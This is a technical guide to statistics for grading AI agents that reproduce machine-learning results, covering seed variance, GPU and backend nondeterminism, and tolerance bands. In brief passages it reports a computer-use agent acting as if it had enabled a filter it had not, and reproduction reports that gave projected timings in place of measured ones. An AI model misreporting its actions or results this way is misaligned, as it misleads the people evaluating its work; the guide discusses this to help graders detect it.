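The mean and standard deviation summarize results well when most runs land near the middle, but in some experiments hardly any do. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a computer-use agent, a model that operates websites from screenshots, to correct specific mistakes. On a copy of a job site, the agent acted as if it had already switched on a filter for remote jobs when it had not. They measured how often the retrained agent clicked the filter on screenshots where it should, and the same training with five seeds gave success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. An earlier draft had reported 0 successes out of 14 and concluded that training could not fix the mistake, a conclusion they have since retracted.

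Sahu and Pandey trained the agent on three separately collected batches of data, with eight seeds each. On this task, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. Roughly a third was variation between runs that neither factor explains. In one case, they retrained an identical configuration and the success rate went from 0.05 to 0.86, so fixing the seed would not have made this experiment repeatable.

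The spread also depended on how the researchers varied the data. When they took subsets of a single batch instead of collecting new batches, the standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18 and there were no complete failures.

Sahu and Pandey estimated how often a comparison of single runs would point the wrong way. They took an improvement of 7.7 points that another group had published for a similar kind of agent and assumed a standard deviation of 0.3, about what they had measured on their harder tasks. With a single run of each method, the better one would appear worse 33% to 44% of the time. For an improvement of 20 points, it would appear worse 25% to 34% of the time.

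These rates apply only where the spread is that large, and the researchers did not rerun the other group's experiment. With a standard deviation of one point, a 7.7-point improvement would almost never change sign. Their own agent learned to stop after finishing a task, with a success rate of 0.97 and a standard deviation of only 0.06. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites an independent study with a more moderate estimate. That study used 693 runs of unchanged training code and found that a one-seed check would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

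With ten seeds, the filter's results fell into two clusters, around 0.09 and 0.80. A statistical test for two peaks gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold. With five seeds, the test gave p = 0.38. Few reproductions include enough runs to detect a second peak this way. A simpler warning sign is a mean and standard deviation that imply impossible values. The five runs above have a mean of 0.53, and Sahu and Pandey give a standard deviation of 0.35. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is therefore −0.17 to 1.23, but a success rate must lie between 0 and 1.

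There are several alternatives, none of which rescues a very small sample:

- Quantiles, such as the median or the value that 90% of runs exceed, don't assume a bell curve. But five runs can't pin down anything near the extremes.
- The bootstrap draws new samples from the measured runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic thousands of times to see how much it varies. It can't produce a failure that no measured run had. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs per game and reliable from about ten, even though they were pooling 26 games.
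- The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest, so one freak run has little effect. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it over the median because it needs fewer runs.

For SharpZO, dropping the lowest and highest of the five runs gives a mean of 79.23, almost the same as the mean of all five. For the filter, the mean is 0.53, the mean of the middle three runs is 0.60, and the median is 0.76. Sahu and Pandey prefer the interquartile mean, which is 0.56 over their ten runs, but that also falls in the gap between the clusters. The interquartile mean protects against a few outliers, but the failures here are too common to be outliers. Listing every run and counting the failures is more informative. If four in ten faithful runs fail, a score of 0.09 is weak evidence that the agent made a mistake.

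### When the paper reports one run and no spread

A single published score gives some information about the expected result but none about how much results vary between seeds. The best way to estimate that variation is to make reference runs and assume that the original runs would have varied by the same amount. The published score of 79.42 is 0.22 above the reference mean. Under that assumption, the difference is less than a third of a standard deviation, which is well within the normal variation between seeds.

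Skipping this step is risky because many results are unstable. In 328 of the 1,029 tasks that Wang and colleagues verified, the highest and lowest of the five reference measurements differed by more than 10% of the published score, although all five people followed the same specification.

If retraining is impractical, a formula for test-set error gives a partial answer. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or 0.45 points at 79.2% on 8,000 images. This estimates how much the score would change with different test images, and Bouthillier and colleagues found that it roughly matched the variation they got by redrawing the data. But a reproduction normally uses the same test set, and the formula leaves out differences between training runs. In the experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, training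 variation was about twice the test-set error. The formula is more useful for a finished model that samples its answers, where it gives an upper limit on the variation between passes.

Another option is to borrow the spread from a similar paper that reports several seeds, but the figures above range from 0.1 to 6.9 points even without the filter experiment. A borrowed spread can be enough to dismiss a gap of 0.2 points, but not to conclude that a gap of 3 points is too large.

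*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed for measurements such as processing speed, where repeated batches within the run show the variation, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy from training. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three training runs with the same objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and each was statistically significant when compared with its own controls. Someone with only one of these runs would have had a significant result and no sign that another seed could reverse it.

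## Allowing for differences in hardware and software

Agents seldom work on the same kind of machine that produced the original result. Salunkhe and colleagues note that their cluster rarely matches the original hardware and software. The same code with the same seed can give a different number on a different machine. Often the change of machine only adds to run-to-run variation, but sometimes it shifts the expected result, and a grader has to treat those two cases differently.

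### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add three numbers in two different orders:

- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 gives 1, because each small number disappears in rounding when the computer adds it to 1.

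In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same result for these three numbers, but other sums still differ in the last digit.

A GPU (graphics processor) speeds up a long sum by giving parts of it to many cores at once and then combining the results. Several things can change the order of the additions or the size of the rounding errors:

- **Timing.** Some operations add each core's result as soon as it is ready, so the order can change between runs on the same machine.
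- **Batch size.** A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, may split a sum differently depending on how many examples it processes together.
- **Number format.** A 16-bit format makes larger rounding errors than FP32.
- **Library version and GPU model.** Some libraries time several kernels at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may not be the same one on another machine. *EigenAI* (2026) adds that the arithmetic units themselves round slightly differently between GPU generations.

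Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that language models give varying answers mainly because batch size varies, rather than because of the timing of the processor cores, which was a common explanation. Generating text normally uses no operations whose order depends on timing, so a server that receives exactly the same batch of requests returns the same answers. But batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

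The lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times. The model always picked the most likely next token (a word or part of one), yet it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels do not guarantee the same answer on a different GPU or with different library versions.

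### How a rounding error grows

A rounding error matters most when two options are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose a different word, and the rest of its answer built on that word. In BF16, more than 90% of a reasoning model's answers to 500 mathematics problems diverged somewhere when the researchers changed the GPUs or the batch size, compared with only 2.2% in FP32.

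Training amplifies small differences too, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes pairs of short training runs that differed only by a slight change to one initial weight. The trained networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions.

Matching accuracies don't show that two machines produced the same outputs, because individual answers can change with little effect on the overall score. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports this for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds. Changing the number format or the type of GPU hardly affected overall accuracy, but it changed the results on 0.5% to 2.5% of question-answering items and 3% to 10% of coding items.

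### How much trained models vary with the seed fixed

For *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained an image classifier 16 times on the same machine with every seed fixed. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Without fixed seeds, the standard deviation was 0.8, so fixing them hardly helped. These figures come from the library versions with the widest spread, but even the most stable combination of versions had a range of 1.6 points. But for one very small network, fixing the seeds reduced the standard deviation from 2.6 to less than 0.1. Of 901 researchers and practitioners surveyed, 83.8% were unaware of such variation or unsure about it.

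Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured smaller effects with newer software. Their image classifier had a standard deviation of 0.28 points with the seed fixed and 0.25 with everything free to vary. They also found that variation from hardware and software does not simply add to variation from seeds. On a larger network, pairs of models disagreed on 14.68% of predictions when only hardware and software caused variation, 14.89% when only seeds did, and about the same or slightly more when both did. This is probably because training amplifies small differences to a similar size, whatever their cause.

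Variation from rounding also doesn't seem to change the expected result, at least in ordinary training. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) repeated experiments with deterministic settings, which make a program add numbers in a fixed order, and found no significant differences.

### What changes when a finished model runs elsewhere

Yuan and colleagues tested trained language models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models always chose the most likely token, so sampling added no variation. For one reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on a 30-question mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups, about the same as the percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses would have. On a 500-question test, it was 1.04 points. In FP32, these fell to 0 and 0.12 points. A model that doesn't write out long reasoning had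 a standard deviation of only 1.71 points on the 30 questions in BF16.

When answers are sampled randomly, a rounding difference acts much like a new seed, so averaging many answers also reduces the variation. For the same reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation across six setups was 1.7 points with 16 answers per question and 0.4 with 64.

The software that runs the model, called an inference backend, can have a larger effect. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (*The Silent Hyperparameter*, 2026) compared five backends with the widely used transformers library, keeping the weights, prompts and GPU the same, and then repeated the comparison on a second type of GPU. The table gives one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

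| Backend | H100 GPU | L40 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | 78.01 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 78.24 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 78.54 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 78.92 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 73.31 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 61.71 |

Changing the GPU moved these scores by at most 0.7 points in either direction. Switching from transformers to Ollama lowered them by more than 16 points on both GPUs. Most of that gap came from two of Ollama's defaults. Ollama penalized the model for repeating words, which hurts accuracy in mathematics because solutions have to repeat numbers and terms. Turning the penalty off raised accuracy by 11.67 points. Ollama also added an extra start marker to the prompt, and removing it raised accuracy by 7.35 points in a separate test. LMDeploy added a similar marker, and removing it raised the score by 4.70 points to 78.24, the same as llama.cpp and SGLang.

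Every H100 score in the table had a standard deviation of zero over 12 seeds, so repeating the test in Ollama alone would not have revealed the problem.

Smaller differences between backends have no consistent direction. Turning off one speed optimization raised the same model's score on a 198-question science test by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp. Such a difference can repeat exactly on one setup, so using a different backend from the one the target names risks a systematic shift. If the target doesn't name a backend, these differences count as part of the run-to-run variation.

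### What deterministic settings cost

| Setting | What stays the same | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | Results on the same type of GPU with the same software | 1.01 to 2.11 times the GPU time for ten common networks; 7.46 times in the worst test |
| FP32 for a finished model | Nearly all outputs across GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes | About twice the time and memory of BF16 |
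| Batch-invariant kernels | Outputs at any batch size, on the same GPU and software | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers |

The figures for training overhead come from Zhuang and colleagues, those for FP32 overhead from Yuan and colleagues, and the kernel timings from Thinking Machines Lab. Some compromises have less overhead. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as stable. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a partial fix that adds less than 4% to the response time but does not guarantee identical outputs.

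Deterministic settings are useful for debugging because any remaining difference must come from a change someone made. They are less useful for deciding whether a result counts as reproduced. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that these settings don't make two GPU architectures agree, so an agent with different hardware can't use them to recover the exact published number. Running more seeds is usually a better use of extra computing time.

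### Checking two machines against each other

If an agent's results differ from the reference runs, someone can check whether the agent's machine caused the difference by running the same code on that machine and the reference machine in two stages.

The first stage is to run a single seed twice on one machine and once on the other. If all three runs agree exactly, changing the machine had no effect for that seed. If they differ, the cause may be visible at the start of the logs. When only rounding differs, the first values are usually almost equal and drift apart later. A changed default can cause an obvious difference in the first training step or in the model's prompt, though some defaults take effect only later.

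The second stage runs several seeds on each machine and compares the averages. The next table repeats the five invented reference runs for SharpZO on machine A and adds invented results from two other machines. Machine B has a different GPU from A. Machine C has the same GPU as A, but its library version has a different default for resizing images.

| Seed | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
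| 1 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| 2 | 79.8 | 78.6 | 76.9 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 80.1 | 79.9 | 77.1 |
| 5 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| Mean | 79.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |

With so few runs, the difference between two means is uncertain by about one point either way. B shows no sign of a shift, although this comparison could miss a shift smaller than a point. C's mean is 1.7 points lower than A's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.7, so C probably has a systematic shift. Comparing only one seed could have been misleading in both cases, since B is 1.2 points below A with seed 2, and C is slightly above A with seed 3.

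Zhuang and colleagues' measurements show that repeating one seed doesn't solve this problem. With the seed fixed, ten runs of an image classifier had an average accuracy of 93.12% on one type of GPU and 93.41% on another, a difference much too large to be due to chance. With different seeds, the averages were 93.33% and 93.32%, so the gap depended on the fixed seed and was not a general effect of the hardware.

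When the check finds a shift, the next step is to change one thing at a time. Installing A's library versions on C would show whether the software is the cause. If the shift remains, the settings, data and hardware are still possible causes.

### When the target is a speed or an amount of memory

A running time measured on one machine is a poor target for another, because a faster GPU shortens it regardless of the method's quality. Training time can also vary widely on a single machine. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, 16 runs of one network with the same seed took between 2,986 and 7,324 seconds to reach their best saved version.

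Papers often report a speed-up, meaning the baseline's time divided by the new method's, to cancel out the speed of the machine. This works only if better hardware speeds up both methods by the same factor, which it may not. For one network, Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic training took 7.46 times as long as ordinary training on an older GPU, but only 2.41 and 1.96 times as long on two newer ones.

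The ratio also depends on the model and the baseline. Pape and colleagues measured how many tokens per second each backend generated on an H100. Dividing vLLM's speed by that of two other backends gives these speed-ups:

| Model | Compared with transformers | Compared with llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.40 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.41 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 30B | 10.35 | 1.35 |

A claim that vLLM is "ten times faster" would be true in one of these six comparisons. A speed-up is a fair target if the agent can time both methods on the same machine, using the paper's baseline, batch size, input length and number format. Both methods must also reach the stated accuracy. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, distinguish optimizations that do the same calculation faster from those, such as lower precision,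 that change the training procedure and can affect the final accuracy.

A speed-up is an unfair target if it relies on a feature that the agent's GPU lacks, or if the agent has to compare its own time with a baseline time printed in the paper. It is also unfair if a newer library has made the baseline faster and the agent can't install the old version. In these cases, a count that doesn't depend on the machine, such as the number of training steps or queries to the model, is a better target.

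Memory use is easier to compare across GPUs than running time, because the same weights in the same format need the same space on any GPU. Peak memory use also depends on the batch size, the length of the text and the library. Some backends reserve most of the GPU's memory in advance, so the measured total may reflect a setting more than the method's needs.

Reported timings need evidence from the run itself. In one task that Wang and colleagues audited, reports gave projected times for the full dataset instead of measured ones, including 206 seconds where the measured time was 32.5 seconds. The measured times would also have passed the numerical rule, so the rule could not detect the substitution.

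### What to record and how much to allow

A grader can only investigate a gap if the submission describes the setup. Wang and colleagues require each reference score to come with the code version and any edits, the software environment, the hardware, the configuration and seeds, the raw outputs and the calculation that produced the score. For language models, Pape and colleagues add the backend and its version, the exact model file and number format, how the software builds the prompt, the settings for choosing tokens and any speed optimizations. They also recommend keeping the score on every test item, which reveals changes that the average hides.

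The original setup is often unknown. Pape and colleagues found that, among 2,257 papers that ran language models locally but released no code, only 36% named the backend.

How much to allow for hardware and software depends on the kind of experiment. If the experiment includes training and the reference runs use different seeds, the spread of their results probably already covers most of the variation that another GPU would add. Wang and colleagues' five reproducers also worked on separate servers, so their results include some differences between installations. Adding a margin for hardware would partly count the same variation twice.

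If a trained model always picks the most likely token, changing the seed may not change its results. The allowance should instead be based on how much the results vary when the same test is run with several batch sizes, GPUs or plausible backends, keeping the prompts and other settings the same.

A known change in a default setting does not justify an allowance. A band wide enough to accept Ollama's 61.87 as a reproduction of 78.47 would also accept many serious mistakes. The agent should restore the intended setting and rerun the test. If nobody knows which setting the authors used, the agent can run both and report both scores, as long as the pass rule specifies in advance which one counts.

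## Setting a numerical tolerance band

A pass rule for a numerical target needs a tolerance band, the range of values that count as a pass. Benchmark designers have set the band as a fixed percentage of the published score, asked the paper's authors for one, or calculated it from reference runs. These methods can give different verdicts on the same attempt. Suppose two agents try to reproduce SharpZO's published accuracy of 79.42% and measure 76.2% and 77.5%. Depending on the method, both pass, only the second passes, or neither does.

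### A fixed percentage of the published score

If a paper states no tolerance, Salunkhe and colleagues accept a point estimate within 5% of the published score. For SharpZO, the band runs from 75.4 to 83.4, so both attempts pass. The invented baseline scores 76.0 and also passes, although it doesn't use SharpZO's method.

The rule takes little effort to apply, treats every agent alike and leaves the grader little room for judgment. If the precision of a paper's claim suggests a tighter or looser band, the grader notes this for a person to review but still applies the 5% band. Evidence that the metric varies between seeds doesn't change the score either. A result just outside the band can earn 7 out of 10 points, which counts as a partial reproduction.

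Salunkhe and colleagues never apply the 5% default to a claim that one method beats another, because a method can score within 5% of a baseline and still perform worse. This exception doesn't cover the SharpZO target, which is a point estimate.

Computing time was probably not the main obstacle to using reference runs instead. The researchers estimate that the 100 targets take about 1,150 hours in total on an H100 GPU, so five runs of each would take about 5,800 hours and cost about $11,500 at the rate they assume. They decided against human reproductions because of the work involved and the difficulty of confirming the intended procedure with every paper's authors.

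### Why 5% means different things for different metrics

The width of a percentage band depends on whether a paper reports accuracy or error rate. An accuracy of 79.42% is the same result as an error rate of 20.58%, but 5% of that error rate is only 1.03 points, which allows accuracies from 78.4% to 80.4%. Both attempts would fall outside that band.

The problem is worst near a perfect score. If a paper reports 97% accuracy, the 5% rule accepts 92.15%, so the error rate can rise from 3% to 7.85%. Several of RECLAIM's targets show how the meaning of 5% changes with the metric:

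| Metric | Published score | 5% band | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision (perfect score 100) | 98.89 | 93.9 to 100 | The shortfall from a perfect score can grow more than fivefold |
| Structural similarity of images (identical images score 1) | 0.9842 | 0.935 to 1 | The shortfall can grow about fourfold |
| Mean squared error, in millionths | 1.259 | 1.196 to 1.322 | A change of 0.07 millionths is enough to fail |
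| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels | 27.69 | 26.3 to 29.1 | The squared error can be up to 38% larger |

A percentage band is often too narrow when the published score is near zero. Tiny errors can differ by large factors between faithful runs. For example, Hans and Bilionis's agent recovered one equation coefficient with errors ranging from 0.014% to 7.3% across runs. If the published score is exactly zero, the band has no width.

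PSNR is logarithmic, so a fixed difference in decibels corresponds to a fixed ratio of squared errors, while a fixed percentage of the decibel value allows a larger ratio as the target rises. At 40 decibels, the 5% rule would let the squared error grow by 58% instead of 38%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss that training minimizes, so a fixed percentage of perplexity corresponds to a fixed difference in loss. For the LayerNorm Scaling target of 25.76, a 5% band on perplexity ends at 27.0, but a 5% band on the loss would accept perplexities up to 30.3.

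The pass rule should state the tolerance in units that suit the metric. Percentage points work for accuracies well below 100%. Near 100%, a limit on the error rate is clearer. For errors that vary by orders of magnitude, the rule can limit the ratio of the new error to the old one. For PSNR, it can limit the difference in decibels.

### Tolerances from the paper's authors

A paper's authors often know which differences matter. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the original paper. These authors also supplied tolerances, meant to allow for sampling or numerical differences between equally correct implementations. A number passes if it is within the tolerance of the correct value.

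In one task, the agent must count the stars in a fixed table that meet four conditions. The expected answer is 864,268. A 5% tolerance would accept an error of 43,000 stars, although any correct program should get almost exactly the same count. In another task, the agent must find the peaks in a distribution of black-hole masses. The middle peak is at 19.0 solar masses, with a 90% interval from 16.7 to 22.2. That interval describes uncertainty about real black holes. The agent starts from the same samples used in the paper, so a correct analysis should differ from 19.0 by much less than the interval allows. An expert can set a suitable tolerance for each of these tasks instead of applying the same percentage to both.

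This method's weakness is that it relies on judgment. Authors know their own program well, but they may never have seen how much independent versions of it differ.

A "±" in a paper may describe the spread between runs rather than a tolerance. One of RECLAIM's targets is an accuracy of 94.57 ± 0.33. If 0.33 is the standard deviation between seeds and a grader uses it as the tolerance, about a third of faithful single runs will fail. The 5% default would be too loose, accepting anything from 89.8 to 99.3.

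### Deriving a prediction interval

A prediction interval is a range, calculated from past runs, that should contain one new run with a stated probability. Suppose there are n reference runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, and someone makes one new faithful run. Two things separate the new run from x̄:

- The new run varies around the expected result μ with variance σ².
- The reference mean also misses μ by some amount, with variance σ²/n.

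If the runs are independent, these variances add up to σ²(1 + 1/n). Nobody knows σ, so s has to stand in for it. To allow for the uncertainty in s, the calculation replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, t, from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The band is then

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

This assumes that the results roughly follow a bell curve. For five runs, t is 2.78 for a 95% interval and 1.53 for an 80% interval. The SharpZO reference runs have a mean of 79.2 and a standard deviation of 0.76, so the 95% interval is

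79.2 ± 2.78 × 0.76 × √1.2 ≈ 79.2 ± 2.3

| Band | Accepted values | Baseline at 76.0 | Attempt at 76.2 | Attempt at 77.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the published score | 75.4 to 83.4 | pass | pass | pass |
| 95% prediction interval | 76.9 to 81.5 | fail | fail | pass |
| 80% prediction interval | 77.9 to 80.5 | fail | fail | fail |

Given these five reference runs, about 2% of faithful runs would land as far from the reference mean as 76.2, so something probably went wrong in that attempt. About 11% would land as far away as 77.5, so that result is unusual but weak evidence of a mistake.

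Two similar-looking formulas give bands that are too narrow. The 95% confidence interval for the expected result, from 78.3 to 80.1, accounts for uncertainty about μ but not for the variation of the new run. With five reference runs, using such an interval as the tolerance band would reject about 32% of faithful runs on average. The mean plus or minus two standard deviations would reject about 14%, because it does not account for the uncertainty in the mean and s.

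The number of reference runs has a large effect on the width of the band:

| Reference runs | 95% band, in standard deviations either side | 80% band |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

If the trusted team had stopped after its first three SharpZO runs, the 95% band would have been 75.0 to 83.0, which is as wide as the 5% band and includes the baseline's score. Going from three runs to five narrows the band much more than going from ten to twenty.

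### Judging the mean of several runs

If an attempt reports the mean of m runs, its own variance falls to σ²/m, and the band becomes

x̄ ± t × s × √(1/m + 1/n)

When the mean of five new runs is compared with five reference runs, the 95% band for SharpZO is 77.9 to 80.5. Machine B passes with an average of 79.2, but machine C, where a different default for resizing images had lowered the scores, fails with 77.5. A single run at 77.5 would have passed the 95% rule.

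This formula assumes that the new runs vary as much as the reference runs. Wang and colleagues avoid that assumption. If the paper reports a mean, each of their reference measurements is also a mean, so the formula for one new measurement applies. They do not allow pooling individual runs from different people.

Pooling 25 SharpZO runs from five groups of five would typically give a band of about 0.8 points either side for a new mean of five runs, compared with 1.0 for a band based on the five group means. But the narrower band would be misleading if the five people's setups differed slightly, because the group means include those differences.

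### Wang and colleagues' reference protocol

Wang and colleagues collect the five measurements for each task as follows:

1. Five people work on separate servers, each starting with a fresh copy of the same version of the released code and the same written task.
2. They may use coding agents, but they may not use one another's scripts or measurements. Each person inspects what actually ran, including how the program loaded the data, chose a checkpoint and extracted the score.
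3. With any open choices settled in advance, each person produces one complete measurement of the statistic in the paper.
4. Before anyone averages the results, the group checks all five setups against the paper and the task. They exclude any measurement that they cannot show to be faithful.
5. They calculate a 95% prediction interval. The task enters the benchmark only if the published score lies inside the band.

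The band is centered on the reference mean, so it doesn't depend on how lucky the published run was. The last step ensures that an attempt that exactly matches the published score passes the numerical check.

The researchers also set a floor, so the band always extends at least 1% of the reference mean in each direction. Without it, five identical measurements would give a band with no width, and an attempt could fail because of rounding. The floor applies when the standard deviation is below about 0.33% of the mean, and it set the width for 197 of the 1,029 tasks. For SharpZO, the floor is 0.79 points and has no effect because the interval already extends 2.3 points.

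Because the floor is a percentage, it has some of the weaknesses of the 5% rule. With a target such as the average precision of 98.89, a result could fall short of a perfect score by nearly twice as much as the target does and still be within tolerance. The floor also shrinks toward zero as the reference mean approaches zero.

A prediction interval can be looser than the 5% rule. With five reference runs, the 95% band extends more than 5% either side of the mean once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.6% of the mean. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so the 328 tasks whose reference measurements spanned more than 10% of the published score usually have bands that extend roughly 13% or more either side.

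MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark of how quickly computer systems train a model to a set quality, limits deviation from its reference runs in only one direction. Its organizers publish reference convergence points, which record how much training a reference program needed over repeated runs. They reject a submission that needs significantly less training than this, because it has probably changed the experiment. They allow a submission that needs more, because the extra training only makes its time slower.

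### When reference runs give a misleading band

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could run the released code of 90 papers and answer questions about the output. The researchers ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval. They had chosen results with little variation, and only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. When a numerical answer was the same in all three runs, the interval was a single value.

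*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the grading failed some correct answers because of tiny floating-point differences. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which an accuracy appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure. The agent reported the value from the file, but the answer key had the one from the figure. The team corrected the grading by accepting unrounded versions of rounded answers and extending the accepted interval at both ends by about 0.001% of the value.

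A result can vary even when all the reference runs agree. For one question, about which line in a plot was highest at a certain point, three runs had given the same answer. After several agents got it wrong with no apparent mistakes, Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer could change. Even if 30% of runs give a different answer, there is a 34% chance that three runs will all give the usual one.

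Another answer differed between the original Python 3.6 setup and Python 3.12 with newer libraries. Repeating the code in the old setup could not have revealed the difference, because every reference run would have used the same libraries.

A mistake shared by all the reference runs is harder to notice, because it moves the whole band. If the trusted team had skipped part of SharpZO's training in all five runs, and their mean had been 78.4 with the same spread, the 95% band would be 76.1 to 80.7. Checking the published score of 79.42 against this band would not reveal the mistake, because the score would still fall inside it, and the attempt that scored 76.2 would now pass.

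Five people who start from the same code can easily share a bug. In one repository that Wang and colleagues used, the data loader silently gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent that used the released code measured a loss of 8.898, while one with corrected code measured 2.288, close to the published 2.303. An error that large would put the published score outside the band, but a smaller one might not, so comparing the five setups with the paper is as important as calculating the spread.

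A correctly calculated band can also be useless when results vary widely. The five success rates in Sahu and Pandey's filter experiment range from 0.00 to 0.86, and their 95% prediction interval extends below 0 and above 1. Every possible result would pass, so a pass is no evidence of a successful reproduction. The band's width reflects how little one run can reveal about that experiment.

### Testing for equivalence

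A prediction interval rejects an attempt only if its result would be surprising for a faithful run. When there are few runs or the results vary widely, the interval is so wide that almost any attempt passes. With an equivalence test, an attempt passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than some margin. RECLAIM, ReplicationBench, CORE-Bench and Wang and colleagues' benchmark all grade attempts without an equivalence test.

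The margin should be the smallest difference that would matter scientifically. For SharpZO, one reasonable choice is half the published score's lead over the invented baseline, or 1.7 points. The usual test then has two steps:

1. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the attempt's expected result and the reference runs' expected result.
2. Pass the attempt only if the whole interval lies between −1.7 and +1.7.

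The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.

Suppose an agent makes five runs that average 78.6, with the same standard deviation as the reference runs. The difference is −0.6, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to 0.3, so the attempt passes. A single run cannot pass, even if it scores exactly the reference mean of 79.2, because its interval extends 1.8 points on either side. If the margin were one point, the agent and the reference team would each need about 11 runs to give a faithful attempt an 80% chance of passing.

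With many runs, the two methods can disagree in the other direction. A systematic shift of 0.3 points would eventually fall outside a prediction interval for the mean, but it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1.7. A prediction interval is better for checking whether the agent ran the same experiment, and an equivalence test for checking whether any difference is large enough to matter. The equivalence test also requires more runs and a defensible margin.

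### Rejecting faithful runs or accepting wrong ones

For a fixed number of runs, narrowing the band makes more faithful attempts fail, and widening it lets more mistaken attempts pass. The next table shows how often single runs would pass, assuming an expected accuracy of 79.2 for the specified experiment, 78.4 with shortened training and 76.0 for the baseline, each with a standard deviation of 0.76.

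| Band | Faithful runs | Shortened training | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the published score | over 99% | over 99% | 77% |
| 95% prediction interval | over 99% | 98% | 12% |
| 80% prediction interval | 91% | 73% | under 1% |
| One point around the published score | 79% | 49% | under 1% |

The prediction intervals accept a larger share of faithful runs here than the percentages in their names, because they are widened to allow for error in the reference mean and standard deviation. The table's rates are calculated as if both estimates were exact.

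No band in the table separates shortened training from faithful runs well, because the shift of 0.8 points is about the same size as the run-to-run variation. Changing the band would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Detecting shortened training requires more runs, or evidence from the code and logs that the agent skipped part of it.

How wide the band should be depends on what happens after the verdict. If a failure would lead people to doubt the paper, a 95% band is safer than an 80% one. The wider band also does less harm if someone inspects how the agent obtained its number, as Wang and colleagues do, because the inspection can catch mistakes that the band misses. If the number is the only evidence, a narrower band is easier to justify, but whoever sets it should report how many faithful runs it is likely to reject.

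### Choosing a band without reference runs

When the budget doesn't cover reference runs, the following procedure uses whatever other information is available. The whole procedure should be written into the pass rule before the scored run.

1. **Decide whether the result should vary.** If the calculation is deterministic, allow only for rounding and floating-point differences. A published 79.42 then covers values from 79.415 to 79.425. If it is unclear whether the result varies, start with a narrow tolerance and make more runs only if the first one misses it. Nadgir and colleagues planned for this in a study with human reproducers, who could need a second and third run if the first missed a floating-point tolerance.

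2. **Choose the scale.** Express the tolerance in percentage points, error rates, ratios or decibels, whichever keeps its meaning across the range of plausible results.

3. **Find an estimate of the spread.** The best substitute is a standard deviation that the paper reports for the same experiment. The next best is one from a similar experiment on the same dataset. The attempt's own repeated runs can also supply an estimate, but a faulty program may give erratic results, and its spread would then widen the band that judges it.

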